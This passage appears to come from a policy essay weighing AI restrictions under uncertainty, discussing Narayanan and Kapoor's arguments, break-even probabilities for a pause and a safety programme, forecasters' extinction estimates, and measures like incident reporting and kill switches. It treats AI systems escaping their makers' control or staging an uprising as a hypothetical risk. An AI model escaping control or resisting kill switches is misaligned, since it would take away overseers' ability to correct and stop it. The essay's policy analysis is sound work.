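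Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions would probably make matters worse. If governments allowed only a few companies to build powerful models, many products would depend on the same model and share its flaws, and only those companies' researchers would have the access needed to study its dangers. Restrictions would also be hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor said freely available models were only months behind the best ones. They don't oppose every restriction. They call export controls on chips a modest intervention and accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare.

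Most of their 2026 essay is about people who misuse AI, and its argument applies less well to an uprising. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, a company has achieved little by withholding its own. But if the danger is that the most advanced systems will escape their makers' control, delaying those systems by even a few months might be valuable, provided people used the time to make them safer.

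Several readers of the earlier essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk from AI if nobody can estimate that risk. One reader added that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. This is a good objection, because "helpful even if the risk is negligible" tests a policy at only one end of the range, and a robust policy has to do well at both. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point in their 2025 paper, where they describe the consequences of AI policies, including inaction, as uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction".

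Another reader defended Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that restricting AI could have enormous downsides, which people who appeal to uncertainty tend to leave out. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves defend their demand for justification by appealing to the liberal principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle gives no reason to think that leaving AI unrestricted is safer.

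The case for the pause also depends on how likely it is to lower the risk rather than raise it. Suppose it would either cut the risk by a quarter or, by handing the lead to someone more reckless, raise it by a quarter. If the risk is 10%, the pause is worth $20 trillion to a government that is at least 55% sure it would help. If the risk is 1%, the government would have to be 98% sure, and at 0.1% even certainty wouldn't be enough. So two people who agree that the risk is 10% could still reasonably disagree about the pause if one is 60% sure it would help and the other only 50%.

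### When "possible but unlikely" is enough

A government doesn't need to estimate the probability of an uprising to justify measures that are worth having anyway. If better hospital security prevents enough ordinary crime to justify its cost, its break-even probability for an uprising is zero. Rules on reporting AI incidents may also be worth having for other reasons, and they produce evidence that could improve later forecasts. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin argues for stronger AI laws and sees signs that large majorities in the US Congress might support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and "kill switches" for AI systems.

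The $10 billion safety programme is justified if the chance of a robot insurrection is at least 1 in 83,000. Calling an insurrection "possible" isn't enough to justify it, because the word covers one chance in a billion as well as one in ten. Most people who say "possible but unlikely" probably mean a chance of at least 1 in 83,000, though a few don't. At David Thorstad's figure of one in 5 million, the programme would save only 166 expected lives, at about $60 million each. Both 0.1% and 10% are above the threshold, so nobody has to decide between them before funding the programme.

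The pause, by contrast, has a break-even probability of about 1%. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Those figures cover extinction by any route, not only through an uprising. A government that used them in the example would reject the pause on the superforecasters' estimate and accept it on the experts'. Both groups could describe their estimates as "possible but unlikely", so that description is too imprecise to decide whether a pause is justified.

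Sometimes a government can wait for a better estimate. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon all but ruled out a collision. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that research can reduce the uncertainty about AI in a similar way, but AI, unlike an asteroid, can become more capable while people study it. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal that the Institute for Law & AI also sets out on its website, warns that delay has risks too. It argues that a "real possibility" of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, combined with deep uncertainty about its effects, justifies building the government's capacity to respond now. To prepare for a possible pause, the government could train inspectors and agree with other countries on how to verify one. These steps would cost far less than $20 trillion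 and would let the government decide later whether to pause.
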